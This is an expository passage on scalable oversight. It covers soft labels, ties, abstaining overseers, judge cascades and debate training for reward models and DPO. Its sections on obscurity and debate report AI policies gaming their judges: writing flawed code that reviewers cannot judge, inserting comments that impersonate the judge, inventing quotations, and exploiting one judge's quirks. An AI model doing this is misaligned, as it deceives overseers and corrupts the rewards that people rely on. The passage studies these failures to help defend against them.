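In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of comparisons at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Replacing a quarter of the hard labels with ties barely changed Llama's accuracy on RewardBench and raised Gemma's by 1.7 points, and larger shares had no consistent effect on accuracy. But replacing a quarter lowered the loss against the exact probabilities from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. Ties evidently stopped the reward models from assigning extreme scores. Training only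 on ties ruined both models, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

A developer can also treat a tie as a third outcome instead of a probability of 0.5. The Rao–Kupper model, an extension of Bradley–Terry, gives the first answer a probability of σ(r₁ − r₂ − log λ) of winning outright, and a tie becomes more likely as λ grows. If the scores are equal and λ = 2, each answer wins a third of the time and they tie a third of the time. The term log λ works like a fixed margin. Liu and colleagues object that this approach needs one extra parameter for three rating levels and three extra parameters for five levels, and that a reward model doesn't need to predict ties.

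In these experiments and those of Furuta and colleagues, a much larger model than the one in training supplied the labels. An overseer of a stronger model is in the opposite position. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes work by Tao and Li in which a weak language model chose the preferred answers and a stronger one trained on its choices with DPO. The results sometimes matched or surpassed those from human supervision, but the weak model gave hard verdicts, so the work doesn't show whether matching or scaling would work better when the overseer is the weaker model.

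### Strength ratings from people

The best evidence that people's strength ratings contain useful information comes from *Llama 2*. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons, in which annotators rated the strength of their preference on a four-point scale. On new helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time when it was marked "significantly better", 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for "negligibly better / unsure". The model predicted choices in the last group only slightly better than chance, but an ordinary hard-label loss would give them the same weight as the others.

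Margins based on these ratings improved the helpfulness model, especially on pairs with clearer differences. But Llama 3's developers dropped the margins in the next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the improvements diminished once there was more data. According to Liu and colleagues, the developers also merged the top two ratings and discarded comparisons with weaker ratings.

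*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculated preference strength instead of asking annotators for it. On pairs with strong preferences, margins alone helped only slightly, because the differences were already large. Soft labels kept the training loss from falling too quickly, and combining them with margins worked best.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, returned to human strength ratings and used them as margins in DPO. To estimate how much to trust the comparisons for each prompt, they trained five pilot policies, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and measured how far each pilot's score gaps on the remaining prompts fell short of the margins. They then trained a small network to predict a scale between 0.5 and 2 from the prompt. Dividing (gap − margin) by this scale makes the loss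 less sensitive where the pilots fell short.

The table shows how often policies based on Llama 3.1 8B beat one trained with ordinary DPO. SimPO is a related method that adjusts for answer length but ignores strength ratings.

| Method | First 400 prompts | Another 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Margins from human ratings | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| SimPO | 61.0% | 58.9% |
| Margins and length adjustment | 62.0% | 56.6% |
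| Margins, length adjustment and learned scale | 68.0% | 65.3% |

Margins alone helped modestly, and they barely helped a model with one billion parameters (50.5% and 50.6%). On the 800 prompts, the learned scale added more than the margins did. Khorasani and colleagues caution that the scale may reflect unclear prompts or the pilots' own errors as well as doubt among annotators. They used one training run per method and a reward model as judge, but GPT-4.1 also preferred the policy with the learned scale in a separate test.

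### Deciding which preferences to trust

A soft label p, the estimated probability that A is better than B, may itself be wrong. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) therefore train the policy to match a pessimistic version of p. At each update, they move p against the policy's current preference by √(ρp(1 − p)), where ρ sets how much error to allow for. With ρ = 0.1 and p = 0.7, the target is about 0.55 if the policy favors A and 0.85 if it favors B. With the same ρ, weak preferences are lost. If p is between 0.5 and about 0.65, the target is always on the opposite side of 0.5 from the policy's preference, so training settles on a tie.

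This caution hurt performance when the labels were good. Kim and colleagues trained a small model on UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-labeled comparisons, using soft labels from a reward model. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, ordinary DPO beat the dataset's preferred answers 43.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% to 43.2% for the robust method, depending on ρ. The robust method did better, by one to two points, only when they mixed 60% of the opposite preference into every label. That much noise reverses the favored answer in every pair, so the robust method may have done better simply because it learned less from misleading labels.

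The differences were larger on a second task, writing reward functions for a maternal health program. The soft labels came from asking GPT-4o-mini about each pair ten times. With no added noise, ordinary DPO won 55.0% of its comparisons and the robust method won 35.3%. With 30% noise, ordinary DPO won 45.0% and the robust method won 63.9%.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, worked with real disagreement between people. One of their datasets, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. They estimated how reliable each annotator was and which answer was most likely better, using each estimate to inform the other. They then dropped pairs that looked like ties and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed.

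| Training method (Llama 3 8B) | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on combined votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the least confident annotations | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the improvement came from choosing better hard labels and dropping apparent ties, which raised the share of discarded pairs from 12% to 29%. The agreement weights helped only when combined with these changes. Filtering by the annotators' stated confidence had mixed effects, since it lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate before the length adjustment. With a stronger base model, Qwen2.5 7B, the full method slightly lowered DPO's score on Arena-Hard.

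In Huang and colleagues' comparison of weighting methods, the weights that worked best also varied fairly little with annotator agreement. The formula for these weights gives a 3-to-2 vote among equally reliable annotators 58% as much weight as a unanimous one, whereas 2p − 1 would give it 20%. A version that varied more, giving the 3-to-2 vote about 3%, did no better than ordinary DPO. Huang and colleagues think such small weights made the overall training signal too weak. Geometric DPO's larger β may avoid the same problem.

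When a developer has only one verdict per pair, the policy can provide a reliability estimate. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) keep a comparison's weight at 1 if the policy agrees with the label or disagrees only mildly, and lower it as the disagreement grows. A weight of 0.5 treats the pair as uninformative, and a weight of 0 reverses the label. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, with some of the labels flipped at random. They measured win rates against ordinary DPO trained on unflipped labels, using a reward model as judge.

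| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Reliability weights | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Conservative DPO did worse than hard labels here too, even though Luo and colleagues gave it the true flip rate. But it used the same probability for every pair. This is label smoothing, and it provides no information about which labels were wrong.

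The reliability weights worked despite being fairly inaccurate. They flagged only 30% to 31% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. Random flips are an easy test because they form no pattern that the policy could learn. The policy could learn a weaker overseer's systematic mistakes, and the method would then keep the mistaken labels at full weight.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how reliably anyone can detect a flipped label from a single verdict. Suppose 70% of people prefer A, and correct and flipped labels are equally common. Even someone who knew the 70% figure would be wrong at least 30% of the time when guessing whether a particular label had been flipped, because a vote for B could be a sincere minority opinion. Disagreement with the policy is therefore a reliable sign of a wrong label only when the preference is clear. For close comparisons, the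 developer needs more annotators or an overseer who reports their own doubts.

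## Letting the overseer abstain

An overseer who can't judge an item can give it a soft label of 0.5 or no label at all. Suppose a model gives the database program a 95% chance of working. Training on a soft label of 0.5 lowers that estimate toward 50%. If the overseer abstains, the estimate changes only through what the model learns from other examples.

When an overseer abstains on an example, the stronger model may still learn to classify it from the examples the overseer does label. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, trained a neural network to recognize sentences in which a chemical causes a disease, using labels from 33 simple rules. All 33 rules abstained on the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration", yet the network classified it correctly. Training on a label of 0.5 for that sentence would have pushed the network toward a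 prediction of 0.5.

When the overseer abstains, a developer can drop the item, give the model a neutral reward, or refer the item to a better overseer. Dropping is the natural choice in supervised learning, where it removes only one example. In reinforcement learning, the model's outputs affect how often the overseer abstains, so the developer also has to consider how much reward the model effectively gets from an abstention.

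### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when to abstain comes from a 1970 paper by Chow. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) explain in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the rule sets a penalty for abstaining and compares it with the expected penalty for the best available verdict. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0.2 for abstaining. A reviewer who is 60% sure that a program works has a 40% chance of being wrong if they answer "correct". Their expected penalty is 0.4, so they should abstain. At 90%, the expected penalty is 0.1, so they should answer. In general, if the penalty for abstaining is c, the reviewer should abstain when their probability that the program works is between c and 1 − c. If c is above 0.5, they should never abstain.

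One kind of mistake may do more harm than the other. If the penalty is 10 for approving a broken program, 1 for rejecting a working one and 0.5 for abstaining, the reviewer should approve only when it is more than 95% confident that the program works, reject when it is less than 50% confident, and abstain in between.

A reviewer following this rule doesn't need an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c = 0.2, anyone who knows the probability is above 0.8 can answer without knowing whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Abstaining may therefore be easier for people than giving a soft label.

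Developers often can't assign a penalty to abstention. They can instead set a maximum error rate for the verdicts and ask for as many verdicts as possible, or set a minimum *coverage*, the share of items judged, and ask for as few errors as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which is to abstain when a verdict's expected loss is above a cutoff. They also show that the overseer only needs to rank items correctly by this loss. A reviewer who always exaggerates their confidence can still abstain on the right programs if the developer uses some true labels to choose the cutoff.

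### Combining rules that abstain

Snorkel shows how a developer can build a training set from overseers that abstain most of the time. Its users write *labeling functions*, short programs that either label an item or abstain. One function in the chemical example looks for the word "causes" between the names of the chemical and the disease. It labels the item "true" if the chemical comes first and "false" if the disease does, and it abstains if the word is missing.

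Snorkel then estimates each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree, without any true labels. The arithmetic is simple for three functions that are better than guessing and make independent mistakes on evenly balanced yes-or-no questions. If two functions have accuracies a₁ and a₂, their agreement rate minus their disagreement rate is (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1). Suppose this difference is 0.48 for functions 1 and 2, 0.32 for functions 1 and 3, and 0.24 for functions 2 and 3. Then 2a₁ − 1 = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so the first function is 90% accurate. The same method gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third.

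Bayes' rule combines the votes. If the 90% function answers "true", the 70% function answers "false" and the 80% function abstains, the odds of "true" are 9 × 3/7, or about 3.9 to 1, which gives a soft label of 0.79. The calculation ignores the abstaining function because it treats abstention as uninformative, which may be wrong for human reviewers. If broken programs are harder to read than working ones, a reviewer's abstention is some evidence of a bug.

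Estimating accuracies helps most when labeling functions often conflict. Ratner and colleagues found that this method labeled 7.0% more items correctly than a majority vote on a radiology dataset with 2.3 votes per item, but only 0.1% more on a chemistry dataset with 1.2. Across several datasets, models trained with Snorkel performed within an average of 3.6% of models trained on large hand-labeled sets.

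The method can fail badly when functions share their mistakes. In an example from the paper, five functions always vote the same way and are right half the time, while five independent functions are each right 99% of the time. If Snorkel treats all ten as independent, it estimates that the identical functions are 100% accurate and the independent ones 50%. Snorkel is designed to detect such dependencies, but a panel of reviewers with the same blind spot could mislead a developer in the same way.

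### Using only some of the weak labels

A developer can also decide which of an overseer's labels to ignore. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* replaces the overseer's labels with the strong model's own answers on questions the strong model probably knows. To find these questions, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether the strong model would answer correctly, and used a cutoff of 0.8. They trained the classifier on science exam questions with true answers. They adjusted the remaining soft labels slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

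The table shows accuracies when Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-14B. In the fourth column, the strong model learned to predict what it knew, but the researchers didn't use these predictions to choose labels.

| Task | Supervisor | All weak labels | Predictions not used | Selective method | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 83.8% | 88.1% | 90.0% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.6% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
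| Commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA) | 79.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

The selective method gained about 2.5 points on each task, but between a third and three-quarters of that gain came from the extra training on exam questions, not from choosing labels. The classifier also became unreliable on harder material, such as grade-school math problems, where it ranked questions the model could answer above those it couldn't only 47.7% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A developer would most need such a classifier on tasks harder than any with known answers.

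The filter in *Trust Functions* is a small neural network that takes the weak supervisor's internal activations at the end of an answer and predicts whether the answer is right. The researchers trained it on questions with known answers, then used it to score the supervisor's answers to new questions and kept only the highest-scoring ones as labels. For the multiple-choice and math tasks, the questions used to train the filter came from different benchmarks than the new ones. The table compares students trained on equal numbers of examples.

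| Task | Weak supervisor (accuracy) | Student | Unfiltered labels | Most confident labels | Most trusted labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%) | Qwen3-14B | 86.0% | 85.7% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Multiple choice | OLMo2-1B (43.1%) | OLMo2-13B | 74.7% | 75.1% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Competition math (AIME) | Qwen3-1.7B (4.3%) | Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
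| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B (28.5%) | OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 40.7% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Trusted labels worked about as well as true ones on the multiple-choice questions, but on chess the OLMo2 student scored 13 points lower with them. Selecting labels by the supervisor's own confidence was often no better than not selecting. The scores didn't transfer well between task formats, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. Strict standards can also discard most of the data. Using a small labeled sample to keep the share of wrong labels below 10% left only 16.1% of the examples.

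### Losing the hard questions

Filtering labels tends to keep the ones for easy questions. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, had a weak model answer each math problem ten times and kept the problems it answered most consistently. Stricter filtering made the labels more accurate, but lowered the average difficulty of the problems from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. The share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. As the filter became stricter, the strong model's performance improved at first and then declined. This pattern fits Burns and colleagues' finding that confidence filtering stops helping once weak labels are fairly accurate.

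To recover some of the lost problems, Shi and colleagues trained the strong model on the filtered set and had it answer the discarded problems. They then added its most consistent answers to the training set and trained a fresh copy. With Llama 3 8B supervising Llama 3 70B on grade-school math, accuracy was 75.2% with all the weak labels, 80.3% with the filtered ones and 81.5% after adding the recovered problems. The corresponding figures for two Deepseek models were 62.4%, 71.1% and 72.9%. Most of the improvement in both cases came from filtering, even though it removed hard problems.

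The trust scores in *Trust Functions* also favored easier chess puzzles. To measure the effect of difficulty alone, the researchers chose weakly labeled puzzles at random but matched their difficulty to that of the trusted set. This raised the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 22.1% to 24.8% but lowered a 14-billion-parameter student's from 38.1% to 35.9%. The result suggests that stronger students may lose more when an overseer skips the hard cases.

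### Referring a case to a better judge

Referral keeps hard items in the training data, but the better judge costs money. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) reduced this cost with a chain of model judges that compare pairs of answers. Mistral-7B, the cheapest, judges each pair first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to GPT-3.5, and if GPT-3.5 is also unsure, to GPT-4. If GPT-4 is unsure too, the system abstains.

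The developer chooses a target, such as agreeing with most human annotators on at least 90% of the pairs judged. Jung and colleagues then set the confidence cutoffs using about 500 pairs that people had already judged. They start with a very strict cutoff and loosen it for as long as a statistical upper bound on the disagreement rate stays below 10%. Even a judge that agrees with people on every pair above the cutoff needs 22 such pairs to show with 90% confidence that it disagrees less than 10% of the time. The guarantee can still fail if the sample is unrepresentative, but the method limits the chance of failure to 10%.

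The system can judge more pairs when its confidence better predicts agreement with people. GPT-4's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.215 on one dataset. Jung and colleagues reduced the error to 0.095 by showing the model examples of five annotators' preferences, one annotator at a time, and averaging its predictions.

The table shows results on real chatbot conversations for a cheaper version of the method that simulates only one annotator. Each test was repeated 1,000 times with different samples, and costs are relative to using GPT-4 for every pair.

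| Judges | Target | Average agreement | Coverage | Runs that met the target | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, never abstaining | 80% | 77.8% | 100% | 13.9% | 1.00 |
| Chain ending in GPT-4 | 80% | 80.2% | 77.6% | 90.5% | 0.22 |
| Chain of weaker models | 80% | 80.3% | 68.3% | 90.8% | 0.13 |
| Chain ending in GPT-4 | 85% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 90.3% | 0.66 |

Raising the target from 80% to 85% tripled the cost and increased the share of unjudged pairs from 22% to 39%. More recent methods try to leave fewer pairs unjudged. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) covers more cases than abstention alone by sending uncertain ones to a second mode of evaluation. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trains a separate confidence estimator, which made judge chains meet their targets more consistently.

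These guarantees have limited value for overseeing models more capable than people. They cover agreement with human annotators, who may be wrong about a program that none of them understands. They also assume that new cases resemble the ones used to set the cutoffs. Jung and colleagues tested the method on answers from models missing from the calibration sample, and it still met its targets over 90% of the time. But those models hadn't been trained against the judges, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning keeps changing in whatever direction earns more reward.

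Referral also helps only with some kinds of uncertainty. If people disagree about which condolence letter is better, a stronger judge can't settle the question. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore built a reward model that distinguishes closely divided preferences from unfamiliar material. During RLHF, they sent only the unfamiliar pairs to a slower judge that reasons before answering. This produced more accurate judgments and better policies than sending the same number of pairs at random.

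### The reward for being impossible to judge

Suppose a policy writes a flawed program in reinforcement learning. A reviewer who can read it accepts it with probability a, for a reward of 1, and otherwise rejects it, for a reward of 0. The expected reward is a. If the policy writes the same program in a way that the reviewer can't follow, the reviewer abstains and the policy receives u. Being impossible to judge therefore pays whenever

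u > a.

With u = 0.5 and a = 0.3, obscurity raises the expected reward from 0.3 to 0.5. A good program that the reviewer would accept 90% of the time would lose 0.4 by becoming obscure. Training therefore encourages obscurity in the programs that the reviewer most needs to understand. If sprawling functions and missing comments happen to earn more when the code is bad, reinforcement learning will make them more common, even without any intent by the policy.

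Dropping the unjudged programs doesn't solve the problem. Most methods subtract the average reward for a prompt, so dropping an output has the same effect as giving it the average reward, since neither produces an update. If the judged programs average a reward of 0.7, an abstention is in effect rewarded with 0.7, and this implicit reward grows as the policy improves.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows how strongly a policy can respond to rewards for abstaining. In its experiments, the model abstained rather than the overseer, but the rewards were the same: 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave in training about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Those 11 rejections, among 750 training questions, were enough to make the model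 take the 0.5 instead of naming 98% of the former capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly.

Replacing the fixed reward with a calibrated probability can create the same incentive. Suppose half of the programs that a reviewer can't follow turn out to work. A calibrated reviewer who can't tell which ones work gives each a probability of 0.5. A flawed program that would get 0.3 if it were readable still gains 0.2 by being obscure.

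The base rate would fall as the policy exploited it. If 50 of 100 obscure programs work and the policy adds 100 broken ones, only a quarter of the 200 work. A reviewer who adjusted to this would give each obscure program 0.25, and the policy would no longer gain by obscuring a program worth 0.3. But the reviewer can discover the change only if somebody can tell which obscure programs work, and sometimes even the model can't. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes arguments with a single false step that neither the debater making the argument nor its opponent can feasibly find.

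The simplest remedy is to keep u, the reward for an abstention, low. At u = 0.1, obscurity raises the expected reward only for programs that the reviewer would otherwise accept less than 10% of the time, and at u = 0 it never does. However, a low u also penalizes honest work that is difficult to judge. Suppose the policy can choose between two honest designs for a program. The reviewer accepts the simple design 60% of the time. The better design always works, but the reviewer can follow it only 30% of the time. The reviewer accepts it in those cases and otherwise abstains, so its expected reward is 0.3 + 0.7u, which exceeds 0.6 only if u is above about 0.43. Discouraging obscurity in the flawed program requires u to be at most 0.3, so no single value of u can also favor the better design.

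Referring some of the abstentions to a better judge can discourage obscure, flawed programs while keeping the better design worth choosing. Suppose the developer sends a random quarter of the unjudged programs to an expert who always recognizes whether they work, and gives the rest a reward of 0.3. The obscure flawed program then gets 0.75 × 0.3 ≈ 0.23 on average, less than the 0.3 it would get if it were readable. An unjudged program that works gets 0.23 + 0.25 ≈ 0.48 on average. This raises the expected reward for the better design to about 0.63, which is enough to make it worth choosing. The expert needs to see only some of the programs, but must be able to judge those correctly.

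If no such expert exists, the developer can try to make the model's work easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trains a model to write correct solutions that convince a verifier, and also to write convincing wrong ones so that the verifier learns to reject them. Training a model to be checkable can make its solutions less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this by having one model solve the problem while a second is trained to rewrite the finished solution so that the verifier can check it. This made solutions easier to follow without reducing accuracy, although the researchers had yet to measure the improvement with human readers. With this arrangement, a developer could give the translator no reward for an unjudged answer without discouraging the solver from attempting difficult work.

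## Judges who give probabilities in debate

A reviewer working alone has nobody to explain an obscure program. In a debate, one model defends the program and another attacks it, so the attacker gains by making the flaws clear. If the judge assigns a probability p that the program works, the simplest scheme gives the defender a reward of p and the attacker a reward of 1 − p. The rewards always add up to 1, so one debater can gain only if the other loses.

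Suppose a program is flawed, and the judge would give it a 30% chance of working after a clear debate. If the defender confuses the judge enough to raise this to 50%, the defender gains 0.2 in reward. The attacker loses the same amount, so it has an equal incentive to clear up the confusion. But that incentive helps only if explaining a flaw is about as easy as hiding it.

Probabilities can also do less harm than hard verdicts when neither debater convinces the judge. If the judge stays at 50% whatever the debaters write, each debater gets a reward of 0.5, so the debaters learn nothing from that question. But if longer arguments move the judge from 50% to 51%, a hard verdict gives the longer argument the entire reward every time, and training makes the debaters wordier.

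### Failing gracefully

Michael and colleagues make a similar case for probabilistic judgments. They hope that if a question leads to arguments too complex for the judge to follow, debate can "fail gracefully" and leave the judge unsure instead of confidently wrong. This requires well-calibrated judges.

Their own experiment gives a partial test. Judges received a base-2 log score, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before the penalty, a judge who is 90% sure expects a score of −0.47, and one who is 92% sure expects −0.40. An extra round that raises a judge's confidence from 90% to 92% therefore improves the expected score by 0.07, which is more than the penalty.

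They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer, and that answer is correct half the time. The table shows the results with human experts.

| Measure | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Calibration error of final judgments | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Judges' average score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

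Judges in consultancies chose the right answer 74% of the time but scored below −1, the score for saying 50% and stopping immediately. A judge with the same accuracy who said 74% every time would have scored −0.83 before the penalty for extra rounds. That penalty accounts for at most about 0.2 of the shortfall, and the rest comes from poor calibration.

Debate improved calibration, but judges in both settings were overconfident when they were more than 90% sure, which is where calibration matters most. In debates, judgments with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. A third of the mistakes in debates involved judges who stopped too early, either after one round or just after changing their minds.

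The debaters' log scores didn't add up to a constant. A losing debater who raises the judge's probability for their side from 10% to 50% gains 2.3 points, while the opponent loses only 0.8. This gives the losing side a stronger incentive to create doubt than the winning side has to remove it.

### Training debaters on a judge's confidence

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to debate and used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Michael and colleagues hadn't trained any debaters. The questions again concerned stories that only the debaters could read.

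Arnesen and colleagues first had to fine-tune the judge because, when asked for a probability, it gave overconfident answers that clustered near the extremes. It also agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. They fine-tuned it on 1,611 debates and consultancies that people had judged, using each person's verdict and stated confidence. About 10% of those verdicts were wrong, but fine-tuning still made the judge more accurate and better calibrated. They trained it to write out its confidence, but the best-calibrated figures came from the token probabilities it assigned to each debater's name.

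To create training data, the debater wrote two versions of each speech, and the debate continued separately from each. A two-turn debate produced four endings and three pairs of speeches to compare. Each speech's score was the judge's confidence in the debater's side, averaged over the endings that followed it.

Ordinary DPO would keep only which speech in each pair scored higher. Arnesen and colleagues instead turned the two scores, C₀ and C₁, into a soft label,

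P(first speech is better) = σ(γ(C₀ − C₁)),

and trained the debater's implied preference to match it. The constant γ controls how strongly differences count, and they set it to 7 for debate. Scores of 0.80 and 0.60 then give a soft label of 0.80, while scores of 0.61 and 0.60 give 0.52. Ordinary DPO would treat both pairs as certain.

They also tried replacing each score with its logarithm or its logit, log(C/(1 − C)). The next table shows how much each version rewards the same ten-point rise in the judge's confidence, before scaling by γ.

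| Rise in the judge's confidence | Raw confidence | Logarithm | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.81 |

After one round of training with each reward, the raw-confidence debater performed best. The logarithm and logit debaters won 41% and 42% of their debates against it. All three beat a debater trained with ordinary DPO, which lost 67% of its debates against the logarithm debater and 71% against the logit debater.

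This seems to conflict with Furuta and colleagues' finding that matching soft labels usually produced worse answers than training on hard ones. One possible reason for the difference is γ, which lets a developer turn a moderate difference in confidence into a strong preference. Hard labels may also have been unusually noisy here, since two speeches for the same side of the same question could easily get nearly equal scores.

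With full training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although training never used the true answers. The comparison of reward types measured only win rates, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy gain came from soft labels.

Consultants trained on the same kind of graded reward also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. Debaters quoted about twice as much of the story after training as before. Consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speeches repeated their first. Debaters' win rates under the training judge correlated at 0.98 with their win rates under an untrained GPT-4o judge. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, evidently because they had learned some tricks that worked mainly on the judge that trained them.

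Probabilities did help with consultancy when Arnesen and colleagues ran a separate consultancy for each answer and averaged the judge's probabilities. Suppose the judge gives A an 80% chance after hearing the case for A, then gives B a 70% chance, and so A a 30% chance, after hearing the case for B. Two hard verdicts would cancel out, but the average gives A a 55% chance. Averaging corrects for a judge who tends to believe whoever is speaking. It raised accuracy from 68% to 72%, compared with 75% when the judge read both cases together and 77% for debate.

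### A critic and eight votes

A developer can also get a graded reward by averaging repeated hard verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and competition-style math problems. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model judge supplies the reward. Their judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model kept fixed throughout training.

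The model in training wrote a solution as the solver, then argued as the critic that the solution was wrong. The judge gave eight independent verdicts. If six favored the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Kenton and colleagues compared this with training that had the same judge but no critic, and with training on the true answers.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
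|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap, but its more important effect came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to add comments impersonating the judge or an approving critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

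The run without a critic had the same graded reward, so grading alone did not prevent reward hacking. Averaging eight votes reduces noise, but a trick that fools the judge every time still gets all eight votes. Kenton and colleagues don't report varying the number of votes, so we can't tell from their results whether eight worked better than one. In preliminary experiments, debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

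Some of the delay in hacking may reflect slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver. But slower training alone would not obviously explain the higher peak. The comparison is also small, with only three runs without a critic and four with one.

The graded reward also encouraged weak objections. If all eight votes accept a correct solution, the critic gets nothing. If it objects to ambiguous wording and wins one vote, it gets 0.125. Kenton and colleagues observed that such objections occasionally earned part of the reward but rarely won a majority. They had told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely did. A majority verdict would have removed the reward for most of these weak objections, but also for a sound objection that convinced the judge only three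 times out of eight.

Without a length limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing more, because the judge favored long critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to lead to hacking by default without some restriction of this kind.

They also tested a weaker judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then learned to invent quotations and falsely accuse the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and nearly restored the accuracy reached with the stronger judge. However, the solver's replies also became more aggressive.

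### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions under which a critic makes a weak judge more accurate. They didn't train the models. A strong model answered a problem and defended its answer. A weaker model then judged the answer correct or incorrect, either from that defense alone or with comments from a critic as well. The critic was free to agree with the solver.

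The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual logic puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual logic puzzles | +15.7 points |
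| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the last two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken. Both conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone.

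Where the critic helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more right ones. This helps in training because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

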